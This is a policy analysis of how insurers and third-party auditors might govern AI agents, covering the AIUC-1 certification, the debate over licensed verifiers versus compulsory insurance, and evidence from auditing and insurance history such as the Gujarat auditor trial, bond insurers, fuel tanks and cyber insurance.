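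Trout and colleagues cite the Closed Claims Project in medicine, which collected malpractice insurers' claims involving anaesthetics and used them to develop safer practices. They credit it with contributing to a sharp fall in deaths, and malpractice premiums fell too. But an AI agent, unlike the human body, might change a lot while researchers wait for claims to settle. Claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who write requirements, and by then a standard revised every quarter will have changed at least four times. Insurers of AI agents will therefore have to learn mostly from near misses and first reports of incidents, and use settled claims later to check whether they drew the right lessons.

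## Guarding against lenient auditors and competing insurers

An audit can enforce a standard only if the auditor reports what it finds and the insurer acts on the report. Either may lose a customer by doing so.

### Why auditors go easy on clients

In most industries, a company chooses its own auditor, pays the fee, and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. Suppose an auditor makes $50,000 a year in profit from the refund agent's vendor and hopes to keep the account for four more years. If it fails the agent over a fault, the vendor may switch to a more lenient firm, which would cost the auditor $200,000. If it overlooks the fault, and there is a 2% chance of being exposed and losing $2 million of other business, the expected cost is $40,000. The auditor can be lenient without taking a bribe or inventing a result, by giving the client the benefit of the doubt on a few borderline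 tests.

Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* notes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of SOC 2. AIUC-1 could have the same problem, because vendors choose among accredited auditors who compete for repeat business.

Supporters of insurance reply that an insurer will be stricter than an auditor because it pays for mistakes. AIUC's co-founder Dattani told The Cognitive Revolution that insurers don't want lax requirements "because they're the ones paying". But Dattani also said that insurers avoid onerous requirements because otherwise nobody would buy their policies. Insurers therefore have reasons to be both strict and lenient, and other industries have examples of each outcome.

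### Bond ratings, bond insurers and ship inspectors

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage-backed securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could try another agency. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

Inaccurate credit ratings alone don't prove that the fees corrupted them, because everyone's models were too optimistic about house prices. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that provide better evidence. In one, an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side. The other compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies,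 one agency paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

In theory, bond insurers should have done better, because they had to pay investors if a bond they guaranteed defaulted, which gave them a reason to be careful. Companies such as MBIA and Ambac had built their business on American municipal bonds, which rarely default, but then began to guarantee mortgage securities too and lost billions. Both had lost their triple-A ratings by the middle of 2008, and Ambac filed for bankruptcy in 2010.

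One reason is that an insurer can be judgment-proof too. If it has $1 billion in capital and guarantees $100 billion of bonds, a 5% loss is $5 billion, of which it can pay only a fifth. Its owners can lose only $1 billion, however reckless the guarantees were. Bond insurers also collected premiums years before the losses, so managers could earn bonuses on business that later proved ruinous. And the insurers relied on much the same assumptions about house prices as the rating agencies, so they weren't an independent check. Some did better, such as Assured Guaranty, which largely avoided the worst mortgage securities, survived, and bought a rival in 2009.

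Shipping has had the same conflict for longer. Classification societies are private organisations that inspect ships and certify their condition. Marine insurers at Lloyd's began the first register of ships' condition in the 18th century, and insurers still usually require a ship to stay certified, or "in class". But the shipowner chooses and pays the society, and an owner facing expensive repairs may look for a more lenient one. The tanker Erika moved from one society, Bureau Veritas, to another, RINA, in 1998. It broke in two off Brittany in December 1999, and French courts later convicted RINA over the pollution.

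In response, insurers often send their own surveyors to older ships. The leading societies agreed that when a ship changes society, the new society must get the old one's records and deal with overdue inspections and repairs. European port authorities also publish how often they detain ships for faults that a society was responsible for. Similarly, an AI vendor that changes auditors could have to give the new auditor the old one's last report, including any failures the vendor hadn't fixed.

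The bond insurers' failure is the more serious warning for AI because agents built on the same model could fail together, as mortgages did. An insurer that accepts an AIUC-1 certificate without examining the evidence would also be relying on someone else's judgement, much as the bond insurers relied on shared assumptions.

### The trial of auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make auditors honest comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, India. High-polluting plants there must submit a yearly audit from a firm they hire and pay. The rules already looked strict. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could strike off any that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

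The system still worked badly. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the readings.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants. About half kept the old system. The others got a package of four changes:

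- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

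Under the old system, 29% of the readings checked falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, many of them just below it, where they would attract little attention. The package cut the rate of false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the treated plants than at the others. The reductions were largest at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for severe violations.

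Some firms audited both groups of plants at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied. This makes it unlikely that the package worked merely by attracting more honest auditors.

The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the treated plants received them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. Higher pay does little if a plant can still bribe the auditor undetected, and re-checks are a weak deterrent if auditors can still win clients by being known as lenient. They have non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped. They caution that the results may not carry over to other industries or countries.

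In the earlier example, a lenient auditor had a 2% chance of being discovered. If it instead faced a 20% chance of a re-check that would expose it, the expected cost of leniency would rise from $40,000 to $400,000, twice the value of keeping the client. An AI insurer could assign auditors from an approved list, pay them out of premiums, and have a second firm retest one agent in five. If a retest cost $40,000, retesting would add an average of $8,000 to the cost of each audit.

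Retesting an AI agent is harder than measuring a plant's smoke again. The second firm would need the same version that the first one tested, and enough tests to tell a false report from chance. The Gujarat regulator could also fine a plant or close it, whereas an insurer can only withhold cover. No insurer took part in the Gujarat trial, and the auditors improved without bearing any of the damage from pollution, so anyone able to assign, pay and re-check auditors, including a government agency, might achieve something similar.

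### Licensed verifiers or compulsory insurance

Several American lawmakers want governments to license private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check AI developers. In the usual proposal, the state sets safety outcomes, and IVOs compete to certify that developers meet them. Supporters, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the policy writer Dean Ball, argue that private experts understand the technology better than officials and can update their methods faster than legislatures can change laws.

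In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (AI Frontiers, 2026), law professor Gabriel Weil reviews state and federal legislation on private oversight of AI developers. California's SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. It failed, but Weil expects similar bills to return. Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 creating a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Certification by one of them would help a company in court but not fully protect it. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs.

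Weil objects that developers would typically choose and pay their IVO, the arrangement that discredited the rating agencies. Competition would then favour the most lenient verifier. The government could take away a lenient IVO's licence, but to recognise leniency it would need experts who could second-guess technical judgements and withstand pressure from powerful companies. If it had such experts, it would have less reason to use private verifiers.

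Legal protection makes this worse. Say a certified developer could spend $100,000 on a safeguard that the standard doesn't require, and the safeguard would prevent $300,000 of expected harm. If the certificate blocks all lawsuits, the safeguard saves the developer nothing, so the developer has no financial reason to install it. If the certificate only halves the developer's chance of losing in court, the safeguard still saves the developer $150,000 in expected damages and is worth buying. Connecticut's weaker protection therefore looks much safer than a full shield. A full shield would also undermine insurers, because a company that nobody can sue needs little liability cover.

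Supporters reasonably reply that a voluntary scheme must offer companies something, because without legal protection a developer might not invite an inspector in at all. That argument is weaker where audits are compulsory, as they would be for the largest developers under the FRONTIER Act.

Weil would require frontier developers to buy liability insurance instead. The insurer would do the verifier's job or hire an independent firm to do it, and would lose money if the assessment was wrong. It would also keep watching the developer, since it would be exposed for as long as the policy ran. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers had enough money. Weil cites Underwriters Laboratories as support because it earned its authority while it answered to fire insurers. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but a faulty product would usually hurt their own customers, so those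 customers want the tests to be strict. A cyberattack by a runaway AI model might hurt a company that had never dealt with the developer, so the developer's customers would have less reason to care how strict the tests were.

The weak point in this argument is that a developer would choose and pay its insurer too. A company that buys insurance only because the law requires it may want the cheapest acceptable policy from the insurer that asks the fewest questions. Having capital at risk is supposed to keep insurers from being that lenient, but the bond insurers had capital at risk as well. The government's job would also be harder than Weil suggests. To decide whether an insurer of AI developers has enough capital, officials must roughly estimate how large the losses could be and how many might come at once, which requires knowledge of AI.

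Weil accepts part of this, warning that bearing risk is necessary but not sufficient for good verification, because policyholders must also share the losses and insurers must hold enough capital. Weil also concedes that when a catastrophe is too big for the insurer to pay for, the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. Weil would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of extreme risks. Trout also favours a compulsory scheme that covers only catastrophic risks, preferably through a specialist insurer or a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders).

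The two proposals are more compatible than the debate implies. An insurer could choose and pay a licensed verifier to examine the developer, then rely on its report. Weil suggests an amendment to the FRONTIER Act could connect the two proposals. The Gujarat trial supports this combination, since it separated auditors from the companies they audited. It gives no reason to think licensing alone would work, because Gujarat's auditors already had licences.

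### Who pays if AIUC certifies a bad agent

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, and arranges insurance for companies that hold them. The security researcher Zack Korman argues that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser considers rating agencies the closest precedent for this arrangement. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC directly.

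How much they would hurt depends on AIUC's share of the losses. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), citing media reports, describes AIUC as a managing general agent, so a licensed insurer pays the claims. Beazley, an insurer in the Lloyd's market, is one reported partner. On top of its commission, AIUC may earn more if claims are low. (Mindgard sells security testing for AI, so it profits from interest in the standard.)

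AIUC's terms are private, so this example uses invented figures to illustrate how the incentives might work. Suppose AIUC earns a basic commission of 15%, plus a 5% bonus in years when claims across all its policies are low. On the refund agent's $405,000 premium, it would earn $60,750 plus a possible $20,250. If the agent causes a $2 million claim, the insurer pays it. AIUC keeps the basic commission but may lose the bonus on every policy. With 40 policies of the same size, that would be $810,000, a real penalty but much smaller than the claim. AIUC would lose more if Beazley or another partner stopped backing its policies, since it would then have no insurance to sell.

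So the founders' reply is somewhat persuasive, but mainly where the insurer behind the policy watches AIUC closely. It is less persuasive when a company gets the certificate but never buys the insurance, which Mindgard describes as optional after certification. If that company's agent fails, AIUC has still earned its fee and loses only some reputation.

Besides Schellman, the outside auditors include the British certification company BSI, which audits companies' policies, processes and controls for AIUC-1. Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation in November. These firms provide a second opinion on paperwork and safeguards, but AIUC decides which firms can do so. By contrast, a certifier under ISO 42001 can get accreditation from an outside body, and iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) includes rules on impartiality and conflicts of interest in its requirements for such certifiers.

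Auditors that also give advice may be checking their own work. Schellman states that it acts only as an assessor and never as a consultant, but Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* offers to help companies "assess, strengthen, and certify" their agents. That may only be imprecise marketing for an ordinary audit, but a customer should ask whether the same people recommend the fixes and approve them. AIUC has a similar problem because its staff help applicants find the gaps before testing them.

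Companies that AIUC certifies also help write its standard. ElevenLabs contributes to the voice requirements, and KPMG (2026), which had one of its AI products certified in August, joined the consortium that advises AIUC. These companies know the technology well, and a standard written without them would probably be worse, but they also have an incentive to favor requirements their own products already meet.

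The October 2026 arrangement with the American accountants' institute, the AICPA, could add a stronger outside check. The Journal of Accountancy, the profession's magazine, emphasises that accountants' licensing rules require independence. An accountant who signs a careless report can lose their licence, a penalty AIUC doesn't control. Accounting firms also review one another's work, and the AICPA has given these reviewers guidance on risks in SOC 2 audits, according to the magazine.

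The arrangement does not make AIUC independent as the author of its standard or shift any insurance losses onto it. The oldest conflict of interest also remains if vendors still choose and pay their accountants. Accountants' independence rules did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving Enron's accounts while earning more from Enron for consulting than for the audit. The SOC 2 half of the package may also change soon, since CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) reports that the institute is taking comments on new criteria until 15 January 2027. A buyer would benefit most from finding out who runs the technical tests under the combined scheme, because if AIUC still does, the accountant's signature adds little assurance about how the agent behaves.

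### How insurers go lax

An insurer that bears all the losses can still lower its standards to win business. Trout acknowledges that critics have documented insurers underpricing risk to gain market share and failing to coordinate. Cyber insurers, for example, mostly could not insist on better security until ransomware claims rose sharply.

Suppose two insurers are competing for the refund agent's vendor. The strict one charges $405,000 and requires a $60,000 repair, while the lax one charges $380,000 and asks no questions. The vendor can save $85,000 by choosing the lax insurer, unless its customers insist on the strict one.

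The lax insurer may take years to learn that its price was too low. Suppose its policyholders all use the same model, and each year there is a 5% chance that a fault in the model causes each of them a $10 million loss. The expected annual loss is $500,000 per policy, well above the premium. But there is an 86% chance of three years without any such loss (0.95^3 ≈ 0.86), during which the lax insurer will look more efficient than the strict one and take its customers. If the losses were independent and the insurer had 100 policies, it would expect about five claims a year and would quickly discover its mistake. Competition is therefore worse at correcting careless pricing when losses are rare and hit many policyholders at once than when they are frequent and unrelated.

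Competition can also discourage insurers from paying for research. Suppose a $5 million project would produce a better test for AI agents and prevent $20 million of claims across the industry. An insurer with a tenth of the market would save only $2 million, so it wouldn't fund the project alone, and its rivals could use the results for free. If all the insurers split the cost by market share, the same insurer would pay $500,000 and save $2 million. Fire insurers shared costs this way when they funded Underwriters Laboratories, and Weil points out that car insurers jointly fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars. An insurer that pays to make a single client's agent safer faces a similar problem, because the client may switch to a cheaper rival at the next renewal.

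Even an insurer that works hard to reduce claims may not reduce harm. In work published in 2015, the law and sociology scholar Shauhin Talesh used interviews, industry conferences and insurers' own materials to study employment practices insurance, which covers employers against claims such as discrimination and harassment. Talesh found that, besides paying claims, insurers offered employers model policies, training and legal hotlines, which shaped what employers thought the law required. Much of this advice presented discrimination law as a litigation risk to manage. An employer could follow it by keeping better records and writing better procedures, even if its managers treated workers no more fairly.

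Talesh's research shows how insurers can redefine compliance, but it did not measure whether discrimination rose or fell. Some of the advice may have helped workers, since a complaint procedure can stop harassment early. The concern is that the insurer saves the same amount whether or not discrimination falls. Similarly, the refund agent's vendor could cut its claims by making the agent more accurate, or by adding a disclaimer and requiring customers to settle disputes privately. The second method is probably cheaper, but the agent would keep making the same mistakes.

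### Safeguards and warning signs

The most important safeguard is to stop the audited company from choosing its auditor. An insurer or an industry body can assign one, pay it a fixed fee, and re-check a random sample of its work. If the company does choose its auditor, it should have to disclose every auditor it has hired and give each new one the previous reports. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that prevent companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and observe a waiting period when staff move between auditing and industry. They also recommend new ways of paying auditors. One example is Transluce's decision to take no money from OpenAI, though few auditors have donors who would make that possible.

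Auditors need supervision too. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which has inspected American auditors of public companies since the Enron scandal. The proposed body could revoke a lenient auditor's accreditation. An outside body of this kind could also take over accreditation for AIUC-1 from AIUC, which would remove one of AIUC's conflicts of interest.

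To keep insurers strict, regulators can require them to hold enough capital to survive many claims from one faulty model. The insurers behind a managing general agent can make it bear a share of each loss. They can also pay its commission over several years, so that they can take some back if claims turn out badly. Insurers can agree on a few minimum safeguards and fund testing together, although competition law limits how much they can cooperate on prices and terms.

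Several signs suggest that standards are slipping, but each also has an innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | What may have gone wrong | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost every applicant passes | Auditors are overlooking faults | Applicants repaired the faults before the final test |
| A vendor changes auditor after a bad report | It is looking for a lenient one | The old auditor lacked the right expertise |
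| Re-checks find many more failures than the audit did | The auditor's report was careless or false | The vendor changed the agent in between |
| Premiums fall while incidents do not | Insurers are fighting for market share | Earlier premiums were too high |
| Insurers drop safety conditions at renewal | A rival is offering cover without them | A better safeguard has replaced the old one |
| Claims fall while incidents do not | Policyholders have become better at avoiding liability | Companies are reporting more minor incidents |

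Outsiders can rarely see these figures, so an insurer or standards body that wants to prove it is strict should publish them. The most informative would be the number of applicants it turned away, the share of agents that failed their first test, the share that failed their last, and the results of re-checks for each auditor. A customer can ask a vendor for some of this information, starting with the name of its previous auditor.

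## Judging whether insurers' inspections reduce harm: boilers, fuel tanks, cars and cyber

Even if auditors stay strict and insurers act on what they find, insurance may not reduce harm. Being insured can make companies less careful, a problem known as moral hazard, so the insurer's inspections and conditions have to prevent more harm than the insurance encourages. The right comparison is with uninsured companies, whose only reasons to take care are the threat of lawsuits, the risk of losing customers and their own interest in avoiding accidents.

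### Prevention or damage control

Trout calls an improvement over that baseline a "net regulatory effect". The invented figures below illustrate this effect for the vendor of the refund agent.

| Situation | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|
| The vendor takes every precaution worth its cost | $200,000 |
| No insurance | $500,000 |
| Insurance without audits or conditions | $650,000 |
| Insurance with weak audits | $550,000 |
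| Insurance with effective audits | $400,000 |

The uninsured vendor takes too little care because of what Trout calls distortions: it may be unable to pay full damages, racing a competitor or too optimistic about its product. Insurance adds $150,000 of harm through moral hazard. Effective audits then prevent $250,000 of harm, so harm falls by $100,000 overall. Weak audits prevent only $100,000. The insurer could truthfully advertise that figure, but the vendor still does $50,000 more harm than it would without insurance.

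Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that most of what insurers do resembles the weak audits. They don't count it as regulation when an insurer merely limits the carelessness its own policies cause. A deductible, for example, at best restores some of the care that the policyholder would have taken without insurance. Trout replies that even small deductibles can change behaviour more than their size suggests. That may be true, but it doesn't show that policyholders become more careful than uninsured companies.

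In the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, Ben-Shahar and Logue make the optimistic case by comparing insurers with governments. They argue that government regulators generally have no better information than anyone else and aren't paid for performance. But even if insurers would regulate better than governments, they might still do more harm than good where no regulator exists.

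Both sides accept that insurance sometimes reduces harm. Trout expects this mainly where market distortions are large. A retailer that loses money through the refund agent's mistakes can switch to another product, so the vendor already has a reason to prevent them. But shoppers whose records leak never chose the vendor and can't switch away from it. Insurance therefore has the most to correct in large, rare accidents that hurt outsiders.

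### Steam boilers

Steam boiler inspections are among the oldest inspections by insurers. After a disastrous explosion in England in 1854, steam users in Manchester formed an association that inspected its members' boilers but at first offered no insurance. According to *State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, explosions killed many people and led to frequent demands for government action, so boiler owners also had political reasons to act.

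The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, combined inspection with insurance. A year earlier, an explosion on the steamboat Sultana had killed more than 1,000 people. The company's inspectors examined each boiler before insuring it and again during the policy. They could find corrosion, cracked plates or a stuck safety valve, which the owner could usually fix with a well-understood repair. Because an explosion could destroy a factory, preventing one could save the insurer far more than the inspection cost.

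Boiler explosions killed hundreds of Americans a year around 1900 and are now rare. Inspections probably helped, but much else changed. Manufacturers replaced iron with steel and riveted seams with welded ones. Massachusetts wrote boiler rules after an explosion at a shoe factory killed 58 people in 1905, and engineers published a national code in 1915 that states later adopted. Electric motors also replaced many small steam engines, so fewer boilers were in use.

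A lower explosion rate among Hartford's customers wouldn't prove that its inspections made boilers safer either. The company could turn down dangerous boilers, so its customers would have had fewer explosions even if its inspectors had never improved one. The Manchester association also shows that inspection can exist without insurance. The insurer may have helped by giving someone a financial reason to keep paying for inspections.

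### Underground fuel tanks

The best-measured success involves underground fuel tanks in the American Midwest. Steel tanks rust, and leaking fuel can contaminate drinking water. Federal rules issued in 1988 required most tank owners to have at least $1 million of coverage for leaks, from either an insurer or a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana all set up funds, which typically charged about $100 per tank per year, regardless of the tank's condition, and a fuel tax paid most of the cost. Michigan's fund became insolvent, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance. Illinois and Indiana kept their funds.

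Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003, using records of about 236,000 tanks. After the switch, the leak rate fell over 20% more in Michigan than in the other two states. That amounted to about 1.5 fewer leaks a year for every 100 sites, or more than 3,000 over eight years. Clean-ups cost an average of $125,000 each, so Michigan avoided spending roughly $400 million.

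Owners acted because of how insurers priced coverage. In 2004, one large insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for one of the oldest single-walled tanks. A station that replaced three 25-year-old tanks could cut its premium by about $3,300 a year, which was more than the roughly $2,700, mostly in financing, that it cost to replace them a year early. Under a state fund, replacing the tanks would not have lowered the owner's fee.

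Closures of leak-prone sites account for about half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois and three quarters of its extra improvement over Indiana. Leaks also fell at stations that stayed open, from 8.1 to 3.5 a year per 100 stations in Michigan and from 6.3 to 3.7 in Illinois. If AI insurance worked the same way, part of its benefit would come from vendors withdrawing their riskiest agents instead of repairing them.

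The study's main weakness is that only one state switched. Michigan also had older tanks, so a 1998 federal deadline for protecting tanks against rust may have had more effect there. But the stations that stayed open in Michigan did more than catch up, going from the worst record of the three states to the best by a small margin. Owners with private insurance might also have concealed leaks to keep their premiums down. Yin and colleagues think this unlikely, because hiding a leak risked a fine of $11,000 a day and buyers normally test a site's soil first.

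The study compares insurance priced by risk with insurance at a flat price, not with a lack of insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz could therefore accept every figure and still argue that private insurance only undid carelessness that the state funds may have caused. Private insurance may also have worked better than liability alone, because small companies can escape fines for leaks by declaring bankruptcy, as Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) point out in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*

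### Cars and drivers

The study that comes closest to the right comparison is Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004), which examined how car insurance and accident liability laws affected traffic deaths in the United States. It included laws that made insurance compulsory, which help show the effect of insurance itself because they push uninsured drivers to buy cover. Discouragingly, the study found strong evidence of moral hazard, according to Trout. However, Trout reports no conclusive evidence that accident rates rose in states that replaced many lawsuits with no-fault compensation, under which drivers' own insurers pay for their injuries.

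Close monitoring appears to counter some of the carelessness. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman (2021) studied American drivers who let an insurer monitor their driving in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to volunteer, and the volunteers then became about 30% safer.

An insurer that doesn't separate those two effects can overstate how many accidents monitoring prevents. Suppose unmonitored drivers have ten accidents a year per 100 people, and the volunteers would have had eight without monitoring. If monitoring cuts their accidents by 30%, the volunteers have 5.6. The gap between the two groups is then 4.4 accidents, but monitoring prevented only 2.4 of them. The same problem would arise in comparing vendors that volunteer for an AI audit with vendors that don't.

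Car insurers have also reduced harm without inspecting their customers. The research institute they fund publishes crash ratings. Trout and colleagues report that the risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27% lower in models from 2010–2016 than in those from 1995–1999, and attribute much of the improvement to design changes that manufacturers made in response to the ratings. This is evidence for shared research and public ratings more than for audits before coverage.

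The medical project that studied malpractice claims is similar. Trout and colleagues report that deaths under anaesthesia fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Doctors who adopted the recommended practices paid 15–25% less for insurance. Drugs and equipment also improved in those years, so the tenfold fall doesn't measure what insurers achieved.

### Company directors and polluters

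Tom Baker and Sean Griffith (2006) found that directors' and officers' insurers often fail to take steps that could meaningfully limit corporate wrongdoing, although they have good reason to monitor companies. One likely reason is that the executives an insurer would monitor help choose the policy, and the company pays for it. The hazard is also hard to inspect, because a reckless decision can look like an ambitious one until it fails. These problems make it less likely that directors' insurers will press Anthropic or OpenAI hard on safety, even though those companies' boards need the cover.

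Chinese pollution insurance also has a poor record. Trout cites a 2022 study by Shiyi Chen and colleagues that found moral hazard, in that insurance was associated with worse environmental performance. A 2023 study by Beibei Shi and colleagues found at best a weak improvement in emissions. Insurance against rare and severe pollution, such as oil spills and leaking tanks, seems to have worked better. Trout argues that this is because insurers focus on possible catastrophes and not on frequent small losses. That explanation fits the theory but rests on a few studies from countries with very different regulators and courts.

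### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest comparison for insuring AI agents. Both involve software that attackers try to break, technology that changes faster than insurers can collect claims data, and many customers who depend on the same few suppliers. Insurers have sold cyber policies for more than twenty years, which is long enough for a large effect on security to be visible.

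Cyber insurance began largely as a way to pay for lawsuits. In 2002, California passed a law requiring companies to report breaches of personal data, and the people affected started to sue. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2015 study in which the average breached company spent $1.07 million on legal costs, $990,000 on detection and investigation, and $170,000 on notifying people. Legal costs were nearly half of these three costs combined. An insurer could save a good part of that money by hiring better lawyers, without making anyone's computers safer.

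Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that cyber insurance helps companies pay for incidents and avoid liability but "does little to actually strengthen their cybersecurity". They say the US government spent a decade hoping insurers would collect good data on attacks, then passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report incidents to the government. They add that attackers change tactics when their targets improve their defences, so past claims are poor predictors of future ones.

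Others view the same history more favourably. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making safeguards such as multi-factor authentication standard. Trout and colleagues also point to improvements, including a data-sharing partnership that large insurers formed in 2021. They argue that if reinsurers had required minimum safeguards sooner, insurers could have spread them before the ransomware surge and made it less severe.

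Cyber insurers may have had too little at stake. According to Trout and colleagues, insurance covers only 28% of an insured company's losses in the average breach. If a $50,000 safeguard would prevent $100,000 of expected losses, the insurer would save about $28,000, so it would not pay for the safeguard. The policyholder would bear the other $72,000, so it would still have a reason to buy the safeguard itself. Because low coverage weakens both moral hazard and the insurer's interest in prevention, cyber insurance may have changed companies' behaviour only slightly in either direction.

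None of this evidence compares attacks on similar companies with and without insurance, and simply comparing insured companies with uninsured ones would be misleading. In a German survey described in heise online's *Protection against attacks*, chemical and pharmaceutical companies were the most likely to have cyber insurance, at about 58%. The researchers suggested that these companies have a particular need for security and lose a lot when their systems fail. Companies that expect more attacks may be more likely to buy insurance, so insured companies could suffer more attacks even if insurance made each of them safer.

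Surveys are also too small to detect a modest benefit. ZEW Mannheim's *Companies Suffered Damage from Cyberattacks and Are Sceptical About NIS-2* found that 4–5% of the German companies surveyed had lost money to cyberattacks in the past year. ZEW Mannheim's *Companies Insure Against Cyberattacks* describes an earlier survey of about 1,200 companies. If half of them had insurance, and insurance cut the risk of a loss from 5% to 4%, the researchers would expect 24 insured companies and 30 uninsured ones to report losses, a gap that chance alone could easily produce.

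### What a low loss ratio can hide

Insurers' financial results are much easier to find than attack rates. The usual measure is the loss ratio, claims paid divided by premiums earned. Trout reports that US cyber insurers had a loss ratio of 32.4% in 2017, even though that year's NotPetya attack alone cost insurers about $3 billion. Trout says insurers usually aim for 40–60%, and that a ratio below 40% suggests they are charging too much.

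A low ratio benefits the insurer, but it can have several causes. For example, an insurer might have 100 policyholders that each pay $10,000 a year. If 20 of them each have a 15% chance of a $100,000 loss that year and the other 80 each have a 2.5% chance, the insurer expects five losses a year.

| What the insurer does | Premiums | Claims | Loss ratio | Expected losses among the 100 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
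| Nothing | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | 50% | 5 |
| Doubles its prices and keeps every customer | $2,000,000 | $500,000 | 25% | 5 |
| Refuses the riskiest 20 | $800,000 | $200,000 | 25% | 5 |
| Excludes attacks that cause half the losses | $1,000,000 | $250,000 | 25% | 5 |
| Gets every company to halve its risk | $1,000,000 | $250,000 | 25% | 2.5 |

Only the last insurer has prevented anything, but all four that acted have the same loss ratio. (Refusing the riskiest companies could reduce losses too, if they improved their security in order to get cover.)

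Loss ratios also differ widely between insurers. Trout looked at insurers that write the largest and most complex cyber policies. Between 2015 and 2017, only about 5% of them had loss ratios above 100%, and even those rarely exceeded 130%, which is about four times the market's 2017 average. Bad luck or low prices probably explain much of this gap, because the worst performers typically recovered within a year or two. For example, an insurer with $10 million in premiums and one $10 million claim would reach 100% however well it inspected its clients. Some of the gap could also come from the best insurers preventing more attacks.

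The policies also differ. *Bridging the Cyber Protection Gap* analysed 41 policies that represented about 80% of the German market and drew on interviews with 23 cyber insurance experts. It found no standard wording and a lack of clarity about what the policies covered and excluded. An insurer with narrow policies can therefore have fewer claims than a competitor whose customers suffer the same attacks.

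The ransomware surge is equally hard to interpret. Loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Schwarcz and Wolff see as proof of how little insurers understood the threat. Trout blames an unforeseen side effect of the pandemic. Premiums then roughly doubled, which would have halved the loss ratio even if attacks had continued at the same rate. Trout reports that premiums and loss ratios have both since returned to earlier levels. Higher premiums therefore can't explain why loss ratios are now lower, but better security, tighter exclusions or fewer attacks could.

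In a 2023 survey, BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, asked insurers for their numbers of contracts, insured events and ransom payments, separately for small and large customers. Dividing events by contracts gives a claim rate that doesn't change when premiums rise. But this rate leaves out uninsured companies, including those that insurers turned away, so it can't show whether insurance reduces attacks. *Modelling maximum cyber incident losses of German organisations* (von Skarczinski, Raschke and Teuteberg, 2023) warns that databases of incidents at companies in general may also be incomplete or unrepresentative.

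For AI, any effect of insurers' inspections has to be separated from a steep overall fall in the incident rate. AIUC compiled an index of AI incidents and another of AI use, and Trout and colleagues report that from 2023 to 2025 incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% in two years, mostly before AIUC had launched. They caution that the data are noisy and cover a short period. At that pace, the overall rate fell by more than half each year, so an insurer whose certified agents had half as many incidents per use as a year earlier would have done no better than average.

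A convincing study would follow audited and unaudited agents that do similar work, include the applicants that insurers refused, and count all incidents, even those that didn't lead to a claim. Insurers could make the comparison fairer by choosing at random which applicants get a full audit first.

### Conditions for success

Several features recur across the successful cases, although no case has all of them. Usually an inspector could recognise the hazard and the owner knew how to fix it. Large policies also help, because an insurer can spend more on each client. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million receive disproportionate attention. AIUC's largest policies are half that size.

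Fuel tank insurance was an exception. Premiums were tiny, but insurers could price the risk from a tank's age, material and history of leaks, which cost almost nothing to check. An AI insurer with small clients could look for facts that are as cheap to check, such as whether a payment system enforces a spending cap or how many customer records an agent can reach. It would still need evidence that those facts predict losses as well as a tank's age does.

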